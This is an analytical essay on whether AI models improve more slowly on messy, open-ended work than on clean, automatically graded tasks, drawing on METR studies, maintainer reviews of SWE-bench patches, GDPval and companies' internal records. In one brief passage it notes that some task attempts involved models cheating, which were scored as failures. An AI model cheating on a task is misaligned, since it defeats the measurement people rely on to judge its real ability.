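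METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour and doesn't claim that its horizons apply to messy work. It expects horizons across all economically valuable labour to range over several orders of magnitude. Kwa explained for METR that building tasks and timing people was so expensive that the team did only what its main result required. He acknowledged that this left too little data for some comparisons between subsets of the tasks.

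## Do models improve more slowly on the messier half of one task suite?

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues made the first direct attempt to find a gap in rates of improvement, and found that models improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of METR's tasks. This doesn't establish that the rates are equal, because the task set was so small that they could have missed models improving half as fast on the messier tasks. Even the messier tasks were also much cleaner than most work.

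### What counted as messy

Kwa and colleagues had noticed that agents struggled when feedback was poor or when they had to seek out information. In two tasks that were especially hard for their length, an agent had to work out a hidden function but had reason to probe it sparingly. In another task, the instructions mentioned a manual for a software interface, but even agents that succeeded typically guessed at the commands and opened the manual only after an error. The team then listed 16 features that they expected to be common in hard real-world work and to affect how well models do.

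| Feature | A task has it if... |
| --- | --- |
| Real-life source | it comes from a real problem or represents a real end-to-end task, and nobody has simplified it |
| Limited resource | success depends on using something that runs out, such as guesses or queries |
| Hard to reset | an agent can't easily get back to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | a fairly weak worker in the field would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of the work |
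| Changing environment | the situation changes even if the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | it is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect |
| Scoring not fully automatic | a program can't do all the scoring |
| Implied purpose | an agent could meet the stated conditions and still miss the point, and the scoring checks for this |
| Unstated scoring | the agent has to choose a course of action without knowing exactly what will score well |
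| Opponents | other agents or programs exploit weak play |
| No answer check | the task provides no way to check an answer along the way |
| Real-time coordination | the agent has to manage several agents, services or processes at once |
| Self-modification | the agent has to change its own code or build itself a new tool |
| Self-improvement | the agent has to make itself better at a wide range of tasks |
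| Information seeking | the agent has to find out things it couldn't be expected to know |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint accounts for much of the difficulty |

Two METR contractors and a researcher labelled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for features of messiness, but not the 66 tasks that take people only seconds. Each feature adds one point to a task's messiness score. A task that allows ten queries to identify a hidden function might score three, for the limited resource, the lack of a reset and the need to seek information. Fixing the leap-year function might score one, because the task comes from real life.

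The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The team estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

The score weights all 16 features equally, and two tasks that each score four may have no features in common. The list also leaves out some of what makes work messy. For example, it doesn't cover whether feedback takes months, and its novelty question is about unusual constraints rather than the need for an original idea.

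### Allowing for task length

Messier tasks in the set tended to take people longer, and very few short tasks had high scores. Since models do worse on long tasks anyway, Kwa and colleagues used each task's length to predict how often models would succeed, and subtracted the prediction from the actual success rate. Each extra point of messiness lowered the result by about 8.1 percentage points, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after the allowance for length. If length predicts 50% success on tasks of average messiness, three more points would bring it down to about 26%. (Elsewhere the paper defines the difference as a share of the predicted rate, which would give 38%.)

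This allowance for length is imperfect. Nguyen and Fithian found tasks of 2 to 30 minutes about equally hard for models, so a straight-line prediction overstates how much harder a half-hour task is than a two-minute one. Models would then do better than predicted on the longer tasks in this range. Since those tasks also tend to be messier, the method may understate the effect of messiness there.

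The choice of features probably biases the estimate the other way. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they picked features partly because these seemed to give current models trouble, so messiness may affect much earlier or later models less. If so, the newest models in the study would look unusually bad at messy tasks, and progress on those tasks would seem slower than it was. The trends on the messier and cleaner halves were still similar, which slightly supports the team's conclusion.

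### The two halves

Kwa and colleagues found that, across tasks of all lengths, models scored lower on the messier half than on the cleaner half but improved at a similar rate. They also compared messier and cleaner tasks separately for shorter and longer tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. The versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 that METR tested solved none of the messier tasks.

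The 40 points are probably approximate. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives the same figure and dates, though its graph covered only 2023 and 2024. The graphs show success rates, not time horizons, so they don't give a doubling time for either half.

The team concluded that they had no evidence of a plateau or a much slower trend on the messier tasks. This doesn't rule out a smaller difference. In the earlier version, Kwa and colleagues describe their checks on realism as "designed to detect large trend differences".

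### How large a rate gap could they have missed?

The 97 HCAST tasks and seven RE-Bench tasks total 104, or about 52 in each half. About a dozen models released since 2023 attempted them. Dividing each half by task length gives four groups averaging 26 tasks, and the group of short, messier tasks may be smaller.

A rough calculation shows how little one can conclude from 26 tasks. Suppose the tasks are independent and a model either always or never solves a given task, which is close to how METR's data look. A gain of 40 points then has a standard error of about 10 points, and the difference between two such gains has a standard error of about 14. Even if the two observed gains are equal, the true gains could differ by up to 27 points at the 95% confidence level. For example, models might have gained 53 points on the cleaner tasks and 27 on the messier ones.

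If the true gains were 40 points on cleaner tasks and 20 on messier ones, a study of this size would miss the difference nearly two times in three. A study with 52 tasks in each group would still miss it more than one time in three. Testing more models on the same tasks wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set.

The real uncertainty is probably larger. The HCAST tasks come from only 46 families, and models tend to do similarly well on related tasks, so 26 tasks provide less information than 26 unrelated ones would. Errors in the labels would also make the two halves more alike, which could hide a difference in how fast models improve as well as a difference in how well they perform.

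### Equal gains in points, unequal gains in log-odds

Two 40-point gains can be unequal in log-odds, as the paper's numbers show. If the messier group has three more features per task on average, the effect of 8.1 points per feature puts its success rate about 24 points below the cleaner group's. The table uses three starting points, with both groups gaining 40 points each time.

| Cleaner tasks | Messier tasks | Rise in log-odds, cleaner | Rise in log-odds, messier |
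| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% to 70% | 6% to 46% | 1.69 | 2.59 |
| 40% to 80% | 16% to 56% | 1.79 | 1.90 |
| 50% to 90% | 26% to 66% | 2.20 | 1.71 |

Models improved about 50% more on the messier tasks in the first row and about 20% less in the last. The messier tasks start and finish lower in every row, so which gain is larger depends on the scale. The claim of "similar trends" therefore applies to percentage points. On the messier half as a whole, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored zero, which has no finite log-odds, so a log-odds trend has to start with a later model.

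### How messy was the messier half?

A program graded every task in both halves, which is partly why Rein's colleague wouldn't call any of them messy. The average messiness score was 3.2, so a task with only three or four of the 16 features could probably fall in the messier half.

If the effect of messiness continued in a straight line, a research paper with a score of 12 would have a success rate 71 percentage points lower than its length predicts. That is not a credible estimate, since success rates can't go below zero and the data stop at a score of 8, but it shows roughly how far ordinary research lies outside the range that Kwa and colleagues studied. Progress might be equally fast on tasks with two messiness features and tasks with five, and still be much slower on tasks with twelve.

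The team also made a messier version of one task, which gives one matched pair. In the original, an agent must find a fact in "the AR report" among local files. In the messier version, the question doesn't name the report, and the files and folders have meaningless names.

| Version | o1's success rate | Human time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 34% | 24 minutes |
| Messier | 50% | 53 minutes |

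People took more than twice as long on the messier version, but OpenAI's o1 did better on it. The original version named the report, and o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed, because the report was actually called the "ARA report". The messier version left out the name, so o1 searched more broadly and found the right file more often. There were only about a hundred attempts in total, so part of the 16-point difference may be due to chance. Still, the result shows that making a task harder for people can make it easier for a model.

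### Should the messier half have been the headline?

In a January 2026 article, Witkin argued that METR should have led with its results on the messier half of the tasks, where no model scored above 30%, because METR itself considers those tasks closer to real software work. He added that the benchmark would then have had much less impact.

He has a point about emphasis, because someone deciding in early 2025 whether to give an agent real work would have learned more from the 30% success rate than from a one-hour time horizon. But the 30% also reflects task length. On messier tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 points, so the best models must have reached at least 40% there. The messier half has more long tasks, which pulled its average down.

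The figure may not hold for o3 either. If every task counts equally, o3's published averages (65% on HCAST and 40% on RE-Bench) come to about 63% overall. If o3 scored only 30% on the messier half, it would have needed 97% on the cleaner half to reach that average, which seems unlikely. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same calculation gives a more believable 79% on the cleaner half. Witkin's graph may predate o3, or the discrepancy may be because the paper gives less weight to tasks from large families.

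The 30% is evidence of a gap in the level of performance rather than the rate of improvement, and forecasts are much more sensitive to the rate. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, halving o1's time horizon delays the arrival of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

Witkin also objects that some tasks or their solutions are public, which could affect the measured rate of improvement. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could check in METR's set, 11 had public solutions and another ten consisted of public tasks. Newer models may have seen more of this material in training. If public tasks are more common in one half than the other, success on that half could rise faster for reasons unrelated to ability.

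When a reader replied on Transformer that the graph must contain some information, Witkin answered that it shouldn't change anyone's mind at all. He said it had some signal but too much noise to work out the details. He accepted the graph as decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, but he thinks everyone already knew that. His dismissal is too broad for the messiness split, because splitting tasks by messiness alone doesn't use human times and so his criticism of those times doesn't apply. The noise from having so few tasks does affect the split.

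### Which features of a task matter?

A rate gap might be easier to find if we knew which features cause trouble. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures, compared with two for o1. But o1 gave up early or submitted an unchecked answer in 16, compared with eight for GPT-4. An agent that repeats a bad command usually gets an error message each time, but one that submits an unfinished answer often gets no sign that it is unfinished. Models may therefore have improved most where the environment gives feedback, as we would expect if there were a rate gap. This is weak evidence, because o1's failures came from harder tasks and the samples were small.

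In 2026, a researcher with access to METR's data tried to answer the question more systematically. GPT-5.4 examined each HCAST and RE-Bench task from inside its environment, with the same tools an agent would have, and rated it on about 25 features. These included whether an agent could check its score with little effort, whether it could recover from mistakes, whether the task resembled common training tasks and whether it needed a new idea. The researcher then compared the ratings with how far four recent models performed above or below what task length predicted.

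The full analysis found few clear effects. The three features that the researcher had picked beforehand as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Among the other features, the only statistically significant effect in the expected direction was that models did somewhat better on tasks they could solve by combining approaches they already knew. This effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

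The researcher still believes that models are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and blames the method and the data for the weak results. All the tasks are automatically graded and most are about software, so they may not differ enough. The yes-or-no ratings were crude, and the researcher had checked only some of them. Attempts in which a model cheated counted as failures, even if the model could have solved the task honestly. Several features may also interact in ways that a simple list can't capture.

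Messiness clearly lowered success rates for models up to 2025 in the first study, but similar features barely predicted success for later models in the second. Models may have caught up on messier tasks, but the difference could also come from the second study's methods. It mostly tested features separately instead of adding them into one score, relied on an AI rater, and had margins of error wide enough to hide a real effect. To find out whether the effect of messiness has shrunk, researchers would have to apply the original 16 labels to the newer models' results.

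## What changes when experts grade work that automatic tests have passed?

When METR split its tasks by messiness, the two halves contained different tasks, which could have hidden or created a gap in their rates of progress. Another approach is to grade the same work twice, first with automatic tests and then by having an expert decide whether it is good enough to use. The task, model and attempt stay the same, so any difference in success rates comes from the standard of success. Double grading isolates this part of messiness and leaves out others, such as missing context and slow feedback.

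In software, the method has shown a large level gap. The evidence for a rate gap is much weaker and depends on the scale.

### METR's first comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an early study with one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study used 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two open-source projects. The projects' developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours, and had written tests, which the model couldn't see.

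The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand to judge whether the project could merge the code (make it part of the official version) without substantial extra work. None met that standard, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Defect | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed them (11) |
| --- | --- | --- |
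| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Much of the rejected work was still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt mergeable. For attempts that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the developers had spent on the whole job. In one case, the agent's function for cutting up text that contains emoji worked as well as the human version, but it was longer, didn't use an existing function that did part of the job, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR thought this would take 15 minutes to fix.

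Four passing attempts are too few to estimate how often such code is mergeable. If half of it were, all four attempts would still be unmergeable about one time in 16. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, and they didn't work on the projects.

### What the maintainers accepted

METR (2026) fixed several of these problems in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents wrote for 95 issues. The agents used five models, released between June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

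The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR treats 68% as a full score. A model whose patches they accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the success rate measured by automatic tests was 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' adjusted rate (standard error 2.7 points) and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rate. These figures imply average success rates of about 58% by the tests and 23% by the maintainers, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that had passed the tests, or just under 60% after adjustment. METR summarizes this as a finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

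Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, although they had passed the tests. Others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), the software executive Simon Ritter points out that good style is partly a maintainer's opinion. METR tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were at least that close, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

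### Is the gap growing?

METR fitted a straight line to the five models' success rates under each grader. The adjusted success rate under maintainers' grading rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the rate under the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. The unadjusted maintainer rate rose 15.5 points a year more slowly than the test rate. The next table gives the implied yearly gains. Its last two rows are approximations around the average success rates.

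| Yearly gain | Tests | Maintainers, unadjusted | Maintainers, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In percentage points | 28 | 12.5 | 18 |
| In log-odds | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| As a share of the average success rate | 49% | 55% | 55% |

The gap between the two rates of improvement is smaller in log-odds, and it slightly reverses when each rate is measured as a share of its average success rate. This is partly because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection, so the maintainers' success rate is the test success rate multiplied by the share of passing patches they accept. If they always accept 40%, a 28-point rise in the test success rate raises the maintainers' rate by only 11 points, and the gap in points grows even though passing patches are as acceptable as before. The maintainers' rate actually rose 12.5 points, so the growing gap doesn't indicate that passing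 patches were becoming less acceptable. A company that counts usable patches would still see slower growth than it would expect from the test results.

The lag doesn't settle the matter either. On METR's trend lines, the unadjusted pass rate from maintainers never gets above about 29%, while the pass rate from tests starts at about 35%, so the two ranges don't overlap. After adjustment they overlap between roughly 35% and 42%, and the lag grows from about 11 months to 12 within that range. With 95 issues, the adjusted rate for one model has a standard error of about six percentage points, equivalent to about four months of progress and far more than the growth in the lag.

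METR also calculated 50% time horizons under each grader.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The horizon doubled 3.6 times from the oldest model to the newest when tests graded the work, and twice when maintainers did. Most of that difference comes from the step between the first two models. METR's 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months shorter under the tests to two months longer, so it can't support a conclusion. The tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and SWE-bench Verified gives those lengths only as broad ranges.

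Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, thinks gaps like these will close quickly. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his argument that even a tenfold gap soon disappears if capabilities double every three to six months. His argument assumes that time horizons based on maintainers' judgments grow that fast too, which the study didn't establish.

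The rate gap in percentage points also depends heavily on which models and projects are included. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the gap fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. Progress was more than 20 points a year slower by maintainers' grades than by automatic tests on two projects, but 12 points a year faster on the third, scikit-learn. The two projects with slower progress each had only one grader, so the difference could come from the graders as much as from the code.

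Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that the maintainers' grades show no improvement since early 2025. The author left out one model at a time and predicted its merge rate from the other four. A flat line gave smaller errors than METR's rising one (0.0100 against 0.0129), but five points are too few to distinguish no progress from moderate progress. However, each point summarises about 95 issues, and by a rough calculation METR's slope is about three times its standard error, so the rise over the whole period is probably real for these models.

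A flat merge rate can also hide improvement. Maintainers accepted about the same share of patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would have failed the tests with the earlier model failed only on code quality with the later one. Readers of *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the study mixed flagship models with mid-sized ones and stopped before Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers considered a clear advance. As of late November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no repeat of the study with newer models.

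Repeating the comparison would probably require different tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended another benchmark because SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated: models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. A model that has memorized the human fix could pass both the tests and expert review, which might hide a gap between the two.

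### How far can we trust the graders?

METR's blinding was imperfect. Maintainers may have recognised an AI's style or remembered the human patches, which their projects had already merged. If they accepted some human patches because they remembered them, the 68% baseline is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low. METR found no evidence that maintainers became stricter or more lenient when they saw the same issue again.

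The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Including it still leaves a level gap, but further weakens the already weak evidence for a rate gap.

Dividing by 68% corrects for maintainers who reject good patches, but maintainers also accept bad ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that coding agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 did so, and nine had no significant benefit or made things worse. If METR's maintainers accepted one in ten of the unusable patches, about 52% of the patches that passed the tests were usable, compared with 59% under METR's correction.

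Ordinary merge records would be a worse measure than asking maintainers for a decision on each patch, as METR did. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analysed 8,106 proposed fixes and found that some went unmerged because of timing or the project's workflow.

Automatic tests are sometimes wrong too. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed them. In a small check of 27 issues, it found only one where the tests had rejected valid patches. But OpenAI warns that tests from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) found that tests both rejected correct patches and passed wrong ones. It reviewed 60 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests but failed a stronger set. Eight were correct, and most of these had failed because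 the stronger tests required details that the issue never mentioned. Of 30 patches that had passed both sets, three were wrong.

### Would agents do better if they knew the standards?

METR gave agents one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't meet the maintainers' standards, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

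FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, tests part of this idea. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and defined what they would accept. Although agents receive the project's general rules on testing, formatting and style, the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. In one task, its code for a long warning message worked but would break if someone later changed where warnings go, which the maintainer considered a reason to reject the patch.

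These results suggest that general rules aren't enough. They don't show how much the rules helped, because the agents didn't attempt the tasks without them. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review. FrontierCode's tasks are deliberately difficult, so its scores can't be compared directly with METR's.

FrontierCode also makes the maintainers' standards cleaner by turning them into criteria that a program or another model can apply. *SWE-Gate* (2026) does something similar with requirements that reviewers raised on real projects, and found that many repairs violated them despite passing the ordinary tests. Developers can train models on requirements written this way, so part of the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers may close quickly, but the part that depends on standards nobody can write down will remain.

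### Double grading in medicine and mathematics

Experts and automatic tests can agree closely when both check for the same thing. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 AI-written claims that an automatic checker had accepted, and found 95 correct. The sample included extra claims that a second checker had disputed, and after adjusting for this, the estimated error rate among all accepted claims was 3.2%. One error gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports similar agreement on scientific computing, where a program accepted 98 of 100 outputs that people judged valid and rejected 98 of 100 that they judged invalid.

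In both cases, the graders had a reference to compare the work with. A doctor who was asked whether an answer would help a particular patient might reject many more answers.

Mathematics has the strictest automatic grader, a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had accepted, because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. A stricter program can catch these placeholders, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person or another AI has to compare the two.

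Human graders are not perfectly consistent either. For *Beyond Compilation* (2026), reviewers judged whether AI-written formal statements matched the original claims. They rejected 54 statements that later models had written and Lean had accepted as well formed. Lean could prove four of these logically equivalent to statements that reviewers had accepted for the same claims. Equivalent statements can still express different claims, so some of the four rejections may have been right.

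### Work with no automatic test

Work can be graded by both an automatic test and an expert only where someone can write the test. Even within software, METR's 2025 study used issues with thorough tests, and those issues may be more clearly defined than most. No automatic test can grade a decision about what a research team should do next, so an expert has no test-passing work to grade again. METR's November 2026 tasks included designing new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers scored that work themselves. Their scores alone can't show how much of a model's failure comes from the stricter standard and how much from the difficulty of the task.

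## What do open-ended tasks and companies' own work records show?

METR's newest tests and the internal records of OpenAI and Google show that models do much worse on open-ended work than on tasks with checkable answers, but they don't establish that models also improve more slowly on it. Over seven months, OpenAI's agents doubled the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks they finish, which is about what METR's trend on cleaner tasks would predict.

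### METR's judgment tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks than METR had used before. On tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

Two other tasks relied on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

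Models did improve at designing evaluations. METR's staff judged newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to be "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the report that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can narrowly clear METR's bar and still not be one its staff would use, or perhaps the two statements cover different sets of designs.

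These grades only rank performance, so they can't show whether moving from clearly below a bar to just above it is more or less progress than a year's growth in METR's time horizons. Knowing when models passed a similar bar on clean tasks would show how far progress on messy tasks lagged behind, but it would take more than one such comparison to tell whether the lag is growing.

METR's results are therefore evidence that models perform worse on messy tasks than on clean ones, but they don't show whether models are also improving more slowly on messy tasks. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often writes about the limits of AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he thinks a fuller understanding will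 take much more work.

METR (2026) saw a similar contrast within a single model when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June. Given 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged the model's overall advance to be roughly on trend, but thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

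By September, METR was using a regular set of such tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and LMCA, a collection of conceptual arguments that people have rated. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) used LMCA again. These scores on less clean work cover only a few months so far, but they will eventually form a longer series if METR keeps giving the tasks to each new model.

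### Workers' ratings across the labour market

A much broader study finds steady progress on ordinary office tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (April 2026), Mertens and colleagues took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and had people who do those jobs rate AI models' output, in more than 17,000 evaluations. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the estimated share of outputs that were at least minimally good enough rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

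The title contrasts two ways automation might arrive. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from failing at a group of tasks to succeeding at nearly all of them. In a rising tide, success rates climb gradually across many tasks at once. Mertens and colleagues found mostly a rising tide, partly because success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer.

This makes their results hard to express as time horizons. In mid-2024, the 50% horizon on these office tasks was three to four hours, while GPT-4o, which OpenAI released around then, had a horizon of about six minutes on METR's software tasks. This difference doesn't show that office work was generally 35 times easier for models. The workers applied a lower standard, and a long office task may include a lot of typing and reading that takes a person time but is easy for a model.

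The rate of progress is just as hard to determine. A rise from 50% to 65% over five quarters is 0.62 in log-odds, or about 0.5 a year, which looks slow. But if the log-odds of success fall by, for example, only 0.1 each time the length of a task for humans doubles, then the time horizon doubled about six times in those 15 months, or once every two and a half months. That looks faster than METR's trend.

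Unreliable ratings would also shrink the measured gain. If workers rated 15% of good outputs as bad and 15% of bad outputs as good, a true rise of 21 percentage points would be measured as about 15. Programs that check answers to clean tasks make fewer such mistakes, so a clean benchmark could seem to rise faster even if the underlying gains were equal.

### GDPval's comparisons with professionals

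OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, also relies on human judgment, but its judges answer an easier question. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same field then judge whether a model's work is better than, worse than, or as good as a human expert's, without knowing which is which. A model's usual score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

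Progress by this measure was very fast. OpenAI reported scores of about 39% for GPT-5 (August 2025), 71% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026), a rise of 2.0 in log-odds over seven months. Human grading alone therefore can't explain whatever slows models down on messy work.

GDPval tasks are clean in most other respects. The instructions are detailed, the relevant files are attached, and the model submits its work once, without a client changing the request partway through. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the instructions so that the model had to work out some of the context. This comparison is close to a matched pair and suggests that missing context is one source of the level gap, but OpenAI would have to repeat it with several generations of models to detect a rate gap.

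The win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning work is. A model whose spreadsheets are always slightly tidier than the expert's could win every time, while one that is brilliant on half the tasks and useless on the rest would win half. The score also has a ceiling, because a model can't do better than win every comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* page lists GDPval-AA, the company's own version of the test, among the ten evaluations in its current index of model intelligence. That version compares models with one another, which removes the ceiling but also removes the human expert as a fixed standard.

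### What agents finish inside OpenAI and Google

Companies' own records cover work that somebody needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks from staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

The average hides large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for inference, the process of running a trained model to serve users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). These results don't fit neatly into the division between clean and messy tasks. A program can check a good deal about inference code, such as whether it runs, how fast it is and whether its outputs are right, while monitoring a training run can mean noticing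 something odd that nobody specified in advance. Agents may have done worse on inference code because it is harder or because it depends more on knowledge of OpenAI's systems.

Another pair of OpenAI statements comes closer to the distinction between messy and clean tasks. In September, OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them. The two claims are compatible, since OpenAI didn't say how often the intern succeeds, but the first probably depends heavily on the tasks being well-defined.

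Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest model, finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but is not significantly speeding up the whole process. How much AI tools speed people up does not show how often the tools succeed unaided. Naam's comparison is the most useful source for Google's success rates by task length.

### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

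Naam compares the companies' records with benchmark extrapolations at 80% success. The first row below is his benchmark estimate for the best model, 26.7 hours, divided by his ratios. AI 2027, in the third row, is a 2025 scenario that forecast very rapid automation of AI research.

| 80% time horizon | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the company's own work | about 12 minutes | about 9 minutes |
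| Implied by benchmarks, same models | 33 times longer | 41 times longer |
| Forecast in AI 2027 | 111 times longer | 114 times longer |
| Implied by benchmarks, best model on September 1, 2026 | 133 times longer | 177 times longer |

The second and fourth rows differ by a factor of about four, or two doublings, which is about seven months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. This part of the larger ratios comes from comparing the companies' work with another developer's best model, so it has nothing to do with messiness. One objection Naam addresses in an addendum is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others.

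Naam didn't have METR horizons for all these models, so he used estimates converted from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Among the public models METR measured directly, the best in November had a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. Naam's converted figure for the best model is 26.7 hours at 80%, about four to six times too long by this reckoning, unless METR hadn't tested that model.

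His same-model estimates match METR's measurements much better. If he used the same company horizons throughout, they are about 6.6 hours for OpenAI (33 × 12 minutes) and 6.2 hours for Google, both inside the range from METR's measurements. So the ratios of 33 and 41 look about right as a comparison with METR's tasks, and the ratios of 133 and 177 look inflated.

A conversion from the index can easily be wrong by this much. The best index score rises by about 14 points a year. If horizons double every 89 days, as they did from 2024 on METR's earlier task set, each doubling corresponds to 3.4 points. If they double every 3.6 months, each corresponds to 4.2 points. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes, so a model at 162.5 would have a horizon of 45 hours by the first conversion and 28 hours by the second. The gap grows with further extrapolation. The index also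 averages over many skills, so the conversion would overstate the software horizon of a model that is unusually good at mathematics.

### What does a 33-fold gap consist of?

Even if the 33-fold gap is correct, messiness in the narrow sense doesn't explain all of it. Part of the gap probably comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's lengths may be for researchers who already know the code. If they are, and newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, as METR's contractors did, a 12-minute OpenAI task would take a newcomer between 1 and 3.6 hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between two- and sevenfold, and Google's 41-fold gap to between two- and eightfold.

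This suggests that a company could close part of the level gap by giving its agents better access to documents and old discussions, without waiting for better models. The gap is still real, because dependence on context is part of what makes real work messy.

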